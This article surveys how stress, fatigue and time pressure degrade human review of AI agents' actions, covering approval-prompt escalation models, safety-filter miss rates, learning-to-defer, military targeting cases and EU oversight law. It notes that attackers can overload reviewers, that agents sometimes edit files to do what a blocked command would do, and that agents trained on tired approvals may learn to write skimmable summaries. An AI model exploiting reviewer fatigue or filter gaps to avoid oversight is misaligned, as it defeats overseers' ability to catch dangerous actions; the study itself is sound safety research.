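The best-known method of inducing stress in a study is the Trier Social Stress Test, which Clemens Kirschbaum and colleagues introduced in 1993. A volunteer prepares a short speech, gives it to a panel that shows no reaction, and then does mental arithmetic aloud, starting again after every mistake. Another method is to have people hold a hand in ice-cold water for up to three minutes. Researchers often measure cortisol in saliva to confirm that the task was stressful.

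In 2016, Grant Shields, Matthew Sazma and Andrew Yonelinas combined the results of experiments on how acute stress affects thinking. Stress reduced working memory by about 0.2 standard deviations and mental flexibility, the ability to switch between rules or tasks, by about 0.3. These effects are small. On working memory, a typical stressed person would score at about the 42nd percentile of an unstressed group. Stress also made it harder to ignore distracting information, but made people slightly better at holding back automatic responses.

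A reviewer under stress might therefore have a little more trouble remembering that a file came from raw invoices, or noticing that an agent has stopped following the user's instructions. Being better at holding back a response might help a reviewer who is about to click approve, but the laboratory tasks are much simpler than reading a command, so this benefit may not carry over.

In 2016, Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand combined 32 studies with 1,829 participants and found that stressed people also took more risks and pursued rewards more. The effect was small, at 0.17 standard deviations overall. It was 0.26 in tasks where taking risks was a bad strategy, and close to zero in the others.

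Few experiments have put people under acute stress and then measured how they use a machine's advice. The nearest evidence comes from research on anxiety and advice from other people. In 2012, Francesca Gino, Alison Wood Brooks and Maurice Schweitzer reported eight experiments in which anxious people sought and followed more advice because they had less confidence in themselves. They were also worse at telling good advice from bad. If this applies to AI systems, an anxious reviewer would accept more of an agent's bad proposals, but people may not treat a machine's advice like a person's.

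But strain does not always increase deference. In 2011, Juliane Reichenbach, Linda Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey had people supervise a simulated industrial process with an automated aid, once by day and once at night after more than 20 hours awake. When tired, participants used the aid more carefully and were less prone to automation bias. They did worse on secondary tasks, probably because checking the aid took more of their effort. Reviewers who know they are impaired may also compensate by taking more care, but a full queue of prompts would make this harder.

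### A minute to decide

Military air defence crews work under stress and short deadlines, with advice from machines. The Patriot is an American missile system whose software classifies the objects that its radar detects. One mode works like an approval gate, with the software recommending a launch to the crew, while in the other the software launches by itself unless the supervising crew stops it.

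On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq War, a Patriot missile crew shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both men on board. The software had mistaken the jet for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, so the crew believed they were under attack. The jet also failed to answer the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft. British investigators found that the crew had about one minute to decide, and that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and trust the system. The investigators concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

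The investigators also blamed overly broad rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles, a probable fault in the jet's identification equipment and the battery's lack of full communications. The crew had little information with which to challenge the software. The deadline prevented them from waiting for better information, but given these other causes, we can't tell how much more it contributed to the mistake.

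Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the system had reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. A commander ordered the crew to ready the launchers, but did not order them to fire. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The crew's error was failing to realise that the system would now fire without their approval, rather than approving a bad recommendation.

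In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, pointed out that real threats had been rare. Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. If the software had mistaken just one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile, it would have produced about ten false alarms alongside the nine real ones. Crews would have had seconds or minutes to decide which were real, with their own lives seemingly at stake.

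### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli military used in Gaza. His sources, six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said that officers often spent only about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. One officer described their own role as a rubber stamp and said they had processed dozens of targets a day.

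The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify terrorists. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Both sides agree that a computer system helped organise intelligence about suspected militants. The 20 seconds, the 37,000 names and the account of how officers used them rest on the anonymous testimony. Six people describing similar practices are better evidence than one, but no published records show how long officers spent on each target.

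Even if accurate, the testimony doesn't show that time pressure impaired the officers' judgment. According to the investigation, the military allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists after a check of a sample found the system right about 90% of the time. If so, the officers were following a policy of deferring to the machine, and a calm, well-rested officer could have done the same. The officers also described pressure from superiors to produce more targets. Twenty seconds is slightly longer than the median decision time at an ordinary approval prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, but far too short to examine the intelligence on whether a person is a militant.

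US Central Command said that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The Washington Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that a targeting system called Maven, which used Anthropic's Claude, had suggested and prioritised targets. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed that American forces were using AI tools. He said the tools could reduce work that had taken hours or days to seconds, and that people would always make the final decision on what to strike.

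A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, but we can't infer from this how long anyone spent reviewing a target, because many teams work at the same time and planners may have approved some targets weeks earlier. Central Command's count covers only the targets that American forces struck, so we can't use it to work out how many of the machine's suggestions people rejected.

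## Can asking for more human review make a system less safe?

Asking people to review more AI actions could make a system less safe if the same few people do all the reviewing. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, independent researcher Emre Turan compares a safety filter that sends a reviewer five of a coding agent's actions a day with one that sends five hundred. After hundreds of harmless requests, the second filter's reviewer may be approving them without reading, including the dangerous one, even though most people would call that filter safer.

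The escalation rate is the share of an AI system's actions that go to a person. Turan argues that raising it can make a system less safe, because a reviewer has limited capacity and each needless question leaves less attention for the next.

Part of that capacity is simply time. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the limit as an inequality:

$$\text{actions to review} \times \text{time per review} \le \text{reviewer's time available}$$

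Suppose our engineer has 200 prompts to answer and each needs 33 seconds, the median for the fuller screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. Proper review would take 110 minutes. With only an hour, the engineer must leave nearly half the prompts unread or average 18 seconds on each. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence that patent examiners become more lenient when they have less time. After promotions that cut their hours per application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Large organisations may have little review time to spare. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes their review capacity as scarce even before agents began proposing changes.

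### A reviewer who tires

Extra questions could also do harm when there is plenty of time, if answering them wears the reviewer down. Turan models this with a simple formula:

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \cdot \max(0,\; \ell - C)\bigr)$$

Here r is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action, ℓ is the number of reviews so far, including the current one, and C is the reviewer's capacity. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 reviews. Each further review lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, until it reaches 20% at the 65th review and stays there.

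Turan applied the formula to a list of 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of them dangerous. Fixed rules scored the clear cases for risk, and a language model scored the rest. The simulated system sent actions that scored above a cutoff to the reviewer and allowed the others. Turan varied the cutoff to find the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

| Capacity (C) | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that got through at that rate | Dangerous actions that got through when the reviewer saw everything |
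|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With C = 25, about 35 of the 83 dangerous actions got through at the best escalation rate, compared with about 47 when the reviewer saw everything. Lower rates did worse because the filter itself allowed too many dangerous actions.

The best rate is as high as 64% partly because two-thirds of the actions on the list were dangerous. Turan chose hard cases, including disguised commands and harmless ones that looked alarming. Dangerous actions are rare at work, so most of those reviews would be unnecessary there, and the best rate would probably be much lower with a decent filter.

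The order of the actions also matters. By the formula, if the dangerous ones had been spread evenly through the list, about 52% would have got through under full review with C = 25, rather than 57%. Many of them probably came late, when the simulated reviewer was already tired. An attacker can also overload a reviewer on purpose, so the reviewer's capacity is a security concern too.

### A hundred actions, five of them dangerous

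A smaller example shows how a filter can miss a dangerous action and still improve the result. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, five of them dangerous, and the reviewer sees them all. The last column uses the refusal rates of Anthropic's testers instead of Turan's formula, on the assumption that these rates fall from 17% to 5% after the fiftieth prompt.

| Place of the dangerous action | Chance of catching it, Turan's formula (C = 25) | Chance of catching it, testers' rates |
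|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 17% |
| 30 | 90% | 17% |
| 55 | 40% | 5% |
| 75 | 20% | 5% |
| 95 | 20% | 5% |
| Expected number caught | 2.7 | about 0.5 |

Now suppose a filter sends the reviewer only 30 of the actions, with four of the five dangerous ones among the first 25. The filter misclassifies the fifth as harmless, so it goes ahead without review. By Turan's formula, the reviewer catches all four, compared with 2.7 under full review.

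At the testers' rates, the reviewer catches about 0.7 of the four. Selective review still catches more than reviewing everything, but more than four of the five dangerous actions get through in both cases. The low starting rate matters more than the decline. If the reviewer stayed at 17% through all 100 actions, they would catch only 0.85 of the five on average. If the starting rate doubled to 34%, a reviewer with the filter would catch about 1.4.

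The filter might also raise the reviewer's starting catch rate, because people miss fewer targets when targets are more common, and dangerous actions make up 13% of the 30 that the filter sends on, compared with 5% of the full list. At the 45% catch rate that Hossain and colleagues found with an ordinary prompt, the reviewer would catch 1.8 of the four dangerous actions. But half of the requests in that experiment were unsafe, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

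### How fast do reviewers really tire?

Turan acknowledges that the paper's main result follows directly from its assumed fatigue curve. Nobody fitted the curve to data from real reviewers of AI actions. It also assumes a fresh reviewer is perfect, which the testers clearly weren't, and it leaves out the benefit of breaks.

The labels are uncertain too, because one person decided which actions were dangerous. To explore how much reviewers might disagree, Turan had a language model label the 125 actions as a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and a strict follower of rules. Agreement among the three was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic character labeled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one 45. Human reviewers may well disagree about such actions too, but this test doesn't measure how much.

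Evidence from radiology suggests a gentler decline than Turan's. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1997 study by Helen Cowley and Alastair Gale of radiologists reading mammograms. The share of cases the radiologists correctly recalled for further tests fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings in a row.

With reviewers like these, the filter in our example would do harm, because missing one dangerous action would outweigh the benefit of reducing fatigue. Even if the reviewers caught only 66% of dangerous actions throughout, they would catch 3.3 of the five by reviewing everything. With the filter, they would see only four and catch at most 78% of them, or about 3.1.

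Fatigue can also lead to false alarms rather than missed danger. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared about 83% of normal mammograms in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. A reviewer of AI actions whose accuracy changed in the same way would block more useful work, but would not necessarily let more dangerous actions through. However, someone approving prompts between other tasks may tire faster or stop reading sooner than a radiologist trained to look for cancer.

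### Deciding when to ask a tired expert

Computer scientists study a related problem called learning to defer, in which an AI system decides which cases to handle itself and which to give to a human expert. In the basic version, the system hands over a case when the expert is at least as likely as the system to get it right. It treats the expert's accuracy as constant, so the three-hundredth case is as safe in the expert's hands as the first. Mou and colleagues let that accuracy change over time:

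$$P_t(\text{expert is right} \mid \text{case}) \ge P(\text{AI system is right} \mid \text{case})$$

The subscript t means the same case might go to the expert at 9 a.m. and stay with the machine at 5 p.m.

One way to protect experts from overload is to limit how many cases each can receive. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a system that does this. It estimates how likely each expert is to be wrong about each case, then assigns a whole batch to keep the total cost of errors low without exceeding anyone's limit. In tests with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts, it reduced that cost by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods. But DeCCaF does not model fatigue, so it treats analysts as no less reliable on their last case than on a similar case at the start.

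Zhang and colleagues' system, FALCON, models the expert's fatigue. It counts the cases it has given the expert and assumes that their accuracy rises as they warm up and later falls as they tire. The system therefore learns to plan ahead, because giving the expert an easy case now could leave them less able to handle a hard one later.

FALCON did better than four other methods on all four sets of images tested. Its average accuracy across different ways of dividing the work was 74.0% on everyday photographs, compared with 71.0% for the next best method, and 84.1% on images of colon tissue, compared with 83.2%. The experts were simulated, and they tired along the kind of curve that FALCON had trained on. When the simulated experts stayed above 80% accuracy throughout, dividing the work between person and machine brought no clear benefit.

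Mou and colleagues' system learns how an expert's accuracy changes over a session, rather than assuming a particular fatigue curve. Where possible, it also checks whether the expert's recent answers were right. The researchers tested it by replaying the real answers of three people who had labelled photographs and whose accuracy had drifted. The system improved accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points compared with a fixed rule, though the smallest gain could easily be due to chance.

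A system can learn much less from an approval prompt than from a labelled photograph, because often nobody finds out whether the reviewer's answer was right. Even when someone does find out, the system can learn only from the cases it sent to the reviewer. If it stops sending cases to a tired expert, it may never detect that they have recovered.

Mou and colleagues also warn that their system takes over more cases when it rates the expert as unreliable, which reduces human oversight just when the system may be wrong. This is a serious objection to using deferral for AI agents. Human review exists partly to catch mistakes that the machine doesn't detect, and a system that is confidently wrong has no basis for requesting review.

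### The filter has to recognise danger

Selective review has the same weakness, since the reviewer never sees a dangerous action that the filter takes for harmless. We can work out how good a filter has to be. Let s be the share of dangerous actions that it sends to the reviewer. Selective review catches more than full review when

$$s > \frac{\text{average catch rate when the reviewer sees everything}}{\text{catch rate of a fresh reviewer}}$$

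In our example, the filter must send reviewers at least 54% of dangerous actions with Turan's formula and 58% with the testers' rates. With the radiologists' rates, it must send at least 85%, because the radiologists tire so little.

Whether real filters are this good depends heavily on the task. Claude Code's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester study, which clears all three minimums. But *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the check in April on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the user's aim was clear but the limits were not. The check missed 81% of the actions that went too far. A filter this weak would send the reviewer only about one of the five dangerous actions in our example, while a reviewer who saw everything would catch 2.7 by Turan's formula.

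Part of the problem was that the check didn't examine edits to files inside the project, which made up about 37% of the 253 actions that changed something. Agents sometimes edited a file to do what they would otherwise have done with a command. Even among the 160 actions it did examine, the check missed 70% of those that went too far and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones.

Anthropic has since strengthened the check. The check's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% in later tests with synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. But those attacks were openly malicious, so the improvement may not carry over to an honest agent that misjudges which files it is allowed to delete.

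A filter could work better if it evaluated a command's effects as well as its text. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that gives a language model a report of the command's effects and keeps the results only if the model approves. For the misnamed file in our first example, such a report could show that the command had erased the whole home directory.

Other ways of reducing the number of questions also have weaknesses. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that a rule such as "always allow" means fewer questions for the reviewer but lets the agent do more unseen. A sandbox, a closed-off environment where the agent can act freely, keeps the agent within limits only if someone has set it up correctly.

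### Should the filter ask or refuse?

If reviewers are as lenient as Anthropic's testers, it might be better to block the actions a filter flags than to ask a person about them. In our example, four of the 30 flagged actions were dangerous. A person would stop about 0.7 dangerous actions on average, while automatic blocking would stop all four but also block the 26 harmless actions. Asking a person is therefore most useful when the filter raises many false alarms and the person has information the filter lacks, such as who owns the files.

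When the safety check in Claude Code's auto mode flags an action, it usually blocks it. The agent then looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user for permission. If the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. By then the reviewer has probably answered few prompts and may have good reason to expect danger. But if most of the blocks were false alarms, the reviewer could learn to approve the next request without examining it carefully.

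People could also check some of what the filter lets through. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for American food-assistance payments. When the AI system flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors if people checked only flagged cases, and 25 met it if people also carried out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases. Even when the system flagged all of those errors, only 21 jurisdictions met the target if people checked only flagged cases.

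Ordinary review made up for some of the filter's failures but also gave people more work. The comparison kept the share of flagged errors that reviewers corrected fixed at 80%, so it doesn't show how the extra cases would affect a tired reviewer.

Turan suggests improving filters by learning from the requests that people always approve or always refuse. This could work if reviewers answer carefully, but Salerno and colleagues caution that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust in the agent. A filter that learned from the answers of Anthropic's testers would allow most dangerous commands.

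## What protects reviewers against fatigue and stress?

Remedies have to match the type of strain. A nap doesn't help a reviewer with 200 prompts to answer before lunch, and a ten-minute break does little for someone who has slept four hours a night all week. Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from doctors, pilots and baggage screeners, though researchers have tried a few on people who use or check AI systems.

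### Lost sleep

The simplest remedy is to limit how long people work. In a 2004 study by Christopher Landrigan and colleagues, trainee doctors in intensive care made 36% more serious medical errors on a traditional schedule, which included shifts of 24 hours or more, than on one that limited shifts to about 16 hours.

A larger trial by Landrigan's group, in six American children's intensive care units, had the opposite result. In 2020 they reported 97 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the shorter shifts and 79 on the longer ones. Trainees on the shorter shifts had more patients each, 8.8 on average instead of 6.7, and the difference in errors disappeared once the researchers allowed for this. An employer who cuts reviewers' hours without cutting the number of prompts or hiring more reviewers could see errors rise for the same reason.

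Protecting time for sleep helps, but people sleep for only part of it. In a 2012 trial by Kevin Volpp and colleagues, trainee doctors on overnight duty handed their phones to a colleague from 12:30 to 5:30 am. They slept about three hours, compared with two for trainees who kept their phones.

Even short naps appear to reduce fatigue. In 1994, Mark Rosekind and colleagues at NASA reported a study of 21 pilots on long flights across the Pacific. Twelve of them had 40 minutes to nap in their seats, one at a time, and slept for about 26 minutes. In the last 90 minutes of the flight, brain and eye recordings showed 34 brief signs of sleepiness among these twelve and 120 among the nine who had no nap. In the final half hour, the pilots who had napped showed none, while the others showed 22.

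Naps also helped doctors and nurses on night shifts in an emergency department. In 2006, Rebecca Smith-Coggins and colleagues randomly assigned 49 of them to nap for 40 minutes at 3 am or keep working. At 7:30 am, those who had napped averaged 3.1 lapses on an attention test, and the others averaged 4.1. But just after the nap, their memory was slightly worse, so a reviewer who has just woken up should wait a while before approving anything important.

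Caffeine helps for a night or two. A 2010 review by Katharine Ker and colleagues found 13 trials relevant to shift workers. Only two measured errors, and in those, people made fewer with caffeine than with a placebo. In 2017, Tracy Doty and colleagues gave people caffeine twice a day during five nights of five hours in bed, and after about three nights it no longer improved their alertness or performance. Caffeine is therefore a poor remedy for chronic short sleep, which laboratory volunteers tended not to notice in themselves.

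Some airlines combine these measures in a fatigue risk management system. The airline uses a mathematical model of sleep and the body clock to predict which schedules will leave crews tired. It then collects fatigue reports from crews, sometimes tests their alertness in flight, and changes the schedules that cause problems. Accidents are too rare to show directly how many of them such a system prevents. A company that reviews AI actions would find the effect easier to measure, because its software already logs every decision and how long it took.

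### Long watches

Norman Mackworth found that observers missed more signals after the first half hour of watching, but their detection did not decline when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. This schedule is expensive because it needs two people for every position.

Shorter breaks make people feel better, but it is less clear whether they improve people's work. In 2022, Patricia Albulescu and colleagues combined 22 samples from studies of breaks of up to ten minutes. The breaks reduced fatigue by about 0.35 standard deviations. They improved performance by 0.16 standard deviations, but that difference could have been due to chance.

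Experts may need breaks less than laboratory volunteers do. European rules normally allow airport screeners to view X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, followed by a break from the images of at least ten minutes. In 2020, Daniela Buser, Yanik Sterchi and Adrian Schwaninger had professional screeners do a simulated task for an hour, with or without breaks. Detection did not fall in either group, but the screeners without breaks reported more distress.

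Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found something similar in 2024 among 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women. As the experts worked through a batch, they raised fewer false alarms, and the share of cancers they detected did not reliably change. This is much stronger evidence than the 1997 study in which radiologists recalled fewer cancers as a session went on. But these experts were doing the job they had trained for, while many people answer an agent's prompts while doing something else.

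Rotating reviewers gives each person a break without stopping the work. But the new reviewer may not know what came before, and in the case of the invoice rows, only someone who remembered the user's first instruction could see the danger. Rotation therefore needs a good handover. In 2014, Amy Starmer and colleagues reported that medical errors fell by 23% after nine children's hospitals adopted a standard way of handing over patients and trained staff to use it.

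Another remedy is to mix known test cases into the actions being reviewed. Airports do this with software that adds an image of a gun or a knife to the X-ray of an ordinary bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, made people less likely to miss rare targets afterwards. The participants also raised more false alarms, so the main effect was on their criterion, meaning how readily they reported a target.

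We can estimate how much this might help a reviewer. If one action in a hundred is dangerous and mistakes in either direction are equally bad, the best criterion for Ada, our invented reviewer with a d′ of 2, is about 2.3, and Ada catches only 10% of the dangerous actions. Four planted dangers per hundred prompts would bring the dangerous share to about 5%. If missing a planted danger costs Ada as much as missing a real one, the best criterion becomes

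$$c^{*} = \frac{\ln 19}{2} \approx 1.5$$

Ada would then catch about 32% of dangerous actions, real or planted, and refuse fewer than 1% of harmless ones. Real people shift their criteria less than this, so the gain would probably be smaller.

Planted tests also measure the catch rate, which ordinary records seldom show. Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code used one such test per person, to measure reviewers rather than help them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed test could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A single miss is too weak a signal for that, because even a reviewer who catches 90% of planted dangers has about a 65% chance of missing at least one of ten tests.

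### Time pressure

Surgeons face a similar problem to rushed reviewers because they can't undo an incision. Many surgical teams now pause before the first cut to confirm the patient, the operation and the part of the body. In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% in eight hospitals that adopted a checklist with this pause. In 2014, David Urbach and colleagues reported that deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% in 101 Ontario hospitals, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One likely explanation is that some teams ticked the boxes without stopping to check, and reviewers might do the same with a compulsory pause.

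Reviewers who record their own judgement before seeing the AI system's answer should be less swayed by a first impression. In the experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, rushed people accepted about a quarter less of the AI system's poor advice if they answered first. Zana Buçinca and colleagues also tested this approach in 2021, along with a 30-second wait and a button that showed the advice only on request. Taken together, the three designs made people less likely to accept wrong advice than simply showing it with an explanation, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most.

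But answering before seeing the AI's advice can make people reject good advice. In a 2022 experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists were less likely to agree with an AI system if they had first recorded their own view, whether the system was right or wrong. Answering first seems to have made them less willing to agree rather than better at telling good advice from bad.

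An approval prompt would need some redesign for this to work, because the agent's proposal is itself what the engineer is reviewing. The screen could first show only the command and ask the engineer whether it reads, changes or deletes files, then reveal the agent's description. That would at least make the engineer look at the tilde. Nobody in these experiments reviewed an agent's commands this way.

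Making actions reversible reduces the need to decide correctly in a hurry. In the companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe a Google Cloud proposal to group an agent's actions so that people can undo each group as a unit. If deleted files went to a holding folder for a day, the engineer could recover the home directory after mistakenly approving its deletion. Some actions can't be undone, such as sending raw invoice rows to an auditor.

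### Acute stress and burnout

People can practise working under stress through stress inoculation training. They learn how stress affects them and how to control it, then rehearse under increasing pressure. In 1996, Teri Saunders and colleagues combined 37 studies of this training. The correlation between training and performance was about 0.30, a moderate effect, and the effect on anxiety was larger. A reviewer could rehearse an emergency in which an agent keeps deleting files and the usual stop command fails.

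Changing the job seems to reduce burnout more than coaching the person. In 2017, Maria Panagioti and colleagues combined 19 studies of programmes for doctors. Changes to the organisation, such as schedules and workload, reduced burnout by 0.45 standard deviations, while programmes aimed at individuals, such as mindfulness courses, reduced it by 0.18. Because the link between burnout and mistakes is uncertain, these programmes are easier to justify as a benefit to reviewers than as a way to help them catch dangerous actions.

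### Fewer and larger decisions

Unlike guards and radiologists, reviewers of AI agents can change what arrives for review. If our engineer's 200 prompts, at 16 seconds each, became 20 larger decisions, the engineer could spend two minutes and 40 seconds on each without working any longer.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends a similar approach in *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead without review. Medium-risk actions also go ahead, but the agent notifies someone. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval, and an automated check removes clear violations before a person sees the queue. If nobody answers in time, the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default, which for the engineer's deletion means keeping the files.

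Bengio and colleagues find the same general approach in government guidance and at several companies. A Singapore framework calls for human approval of high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything the user has put off limits. OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world effects, required a person to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some risky tasks. This agreement is weaker evidence that the approach works than it may seem, because companies and governments can copy one another's designs even if no one has measured the results.

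A single decision can also cover too much for a person to review well. In 2006, SmartBear, a company that sells code-review software, published a study of about 2,500 code reviews at Cisco. Reviewers found far fewer defects per line once a change exceeded a few hundred lines. Larger changes may have contained fewer defects per line to begin with, but reviewers plausibly skimmed them. A plan is usually much shorter than the work it describes, and Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single requests. However, an agent can depart from an approved plan, so people who review plans also need a way to detect departures.

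An automated check could protect reviewers against fatigue and stress if it recognises enough of the dangerous actions. Claude Code's check did so for plainly dangerous commands but was much less reliable on ambiguous tasks.

The best-tested change to the approval prompt is the more detailed version in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, which helped people tell safe requests from unsafe ones. Each participant answered only about a dozen prompts, so we don't know whether they would still read the extra detail after three hours of reviewing.

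### Does overseeing agents erode the skills it needs?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", which they consider a more basic problem than long sessions. They build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are less prepared to take over when it fails.

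Developers often train AI agents on people's reactions, and a tired reviewer may approve anything that sounds fluent. If the developer treats those approvals as signs of success, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Problems then become even harder for reviewers to notice, and their approvals become even less informative.

The claim combines a short-term effect with a long-term one. Within a session, people may stop paying attention. Over months or years, they may lose the knowledge they need to judge an action, such as what an unquoted tilde does. A night's sleep could restore their attention but not that knowledge.

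Some of the best evidence for the long-term effect comes from doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the doctors' clinics introduced an AI aid. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not randomised, so different patients or heavier workloads might explain some of the fall. The doctors had also been using an AI aid rather than reviewing an AI agent's actions.

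Mitchell and colleagues also cite brain recordings showing weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model. This evidence is much less convincing, because weaker connectivity while a machine does some of the writing doesn't show that people have lost any ability. Some people even get better at checking. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed more hidden defects in the second half of the session, after learning which of their earlier solutions had failed. Whether overseeing an agent erodes or builds skill may depend heavily on whether people find out about their mistakes.

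Mitchell and colleagues propose that people keep their skills by regularly doing the underlying task without AI. This has some support from a 2014 study in which Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation turned off. The pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly sound, while many had trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and working out the next step without the usual displays. If the same is true of programmers, an engineer might still type commands correctly but struggle to work out what a long series of them has done. Practice should therefore include understanding a whole task.

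They also propose role separation, so that the reviewer does not benefit from approving the action. Outside AI, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a similar idea with 473 polluting factories in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a common fund and knew that others might recheck their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from separating the roles.

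Role separation has a drawback for engineers, because the person who wants the work finished is often the one who knows which files matter, and an independent reviewer would have to ask them. Separation may make most sense for a small number of actions, such as changes to a live database.

The evidence behind these proposals is uneven, and little of it comes from people reviewing agents.

| Proposal | Closest people tested | Result |
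|---|---|---|
| Screens that make consequences clear | Volunteers reviewing an agent's requests | Better discrimination and more refusals |
| Own judgement before the AI's | People receiving AI advice | Less poor advice accepted, but sometimes less good advice too |
| Planted errors | Volunteers searching images | Fewer misses, more false alarms |
| Enforced breaks | Laboratory observers and baggage screeners | Mixed effects on performance |
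| Practice without AI | Airline pilots | Skills decline unevenly; no direct test of practice |
| Role separation | Factory auditors | Far fewer false reports |

Mitchell and colleagues propose monitoring how quickly reviewers answer and how often they refuse, but they warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the data to judge reviewers' performance. Reviewers might also learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing more carefully. For example, if the software flags answers given in under ten seconds, reviewers can wait ten seconds before clicking.

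Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions in the middle of a plan, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The two tasks do differ, but that doesn't show that people can't learn the new one. We would need to follow the same reviewers for months to find out.

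They partly agree with the objection that better tools will solve the problem, but they worry that an explanation helps only if people engage with it, and that no screen can give a reviewer rest or the right expertise. They answer the final objection, that better-aligned AI systems will make human oversight unnecessary, by arguing that people use oversight now, that even good systems will still fail sometimes, and that training on approval doesn't help if the people approving are worn out. This reply is strongest for today's agents. It doesn't rule out a future in which a machine reviewer makes so few mistakes that a person adds nothing, and Anthropic's testers added very little to the automated check even in 2026.

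### What the AI Act requires

The best-known legal requirement for human oversight is in the European Union's AI Act. *Article 14*, published by the European Commission, applies to high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and policing. An ordinary coding agent would not normally count as high-risk, so the requirement probably doesn't protect the engineer with the misnamed file.

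Article 14 mainly concerns how companies design these systems. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for problems, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but awareness is a modest protection because people can know about a bias and still have it when they are tired.

When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other bodily features, EU law requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control or asylum if it would be disproportionate. Adding a second reviewer does not always double the amount of checking. In a 2018 experiment by Dietlind Cymek, people who shared the job of monitoring an automated system with a partner checked it less than people who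 worked alone.

The article doesn't mention hours, workload, breaks or rest. The European Commission's *Article 26* comes slightly closer by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". A lawyer could argue that support includes enough time to review each case, but the text doesn't say so, and it leaves organisations free to arrange their own resources. General EU working-time law applies to most employees. It normally gives them 11 hours of rest a day and limits the average week to 48 hours, but a reviewer can face 500 prompts while working well within those limits.

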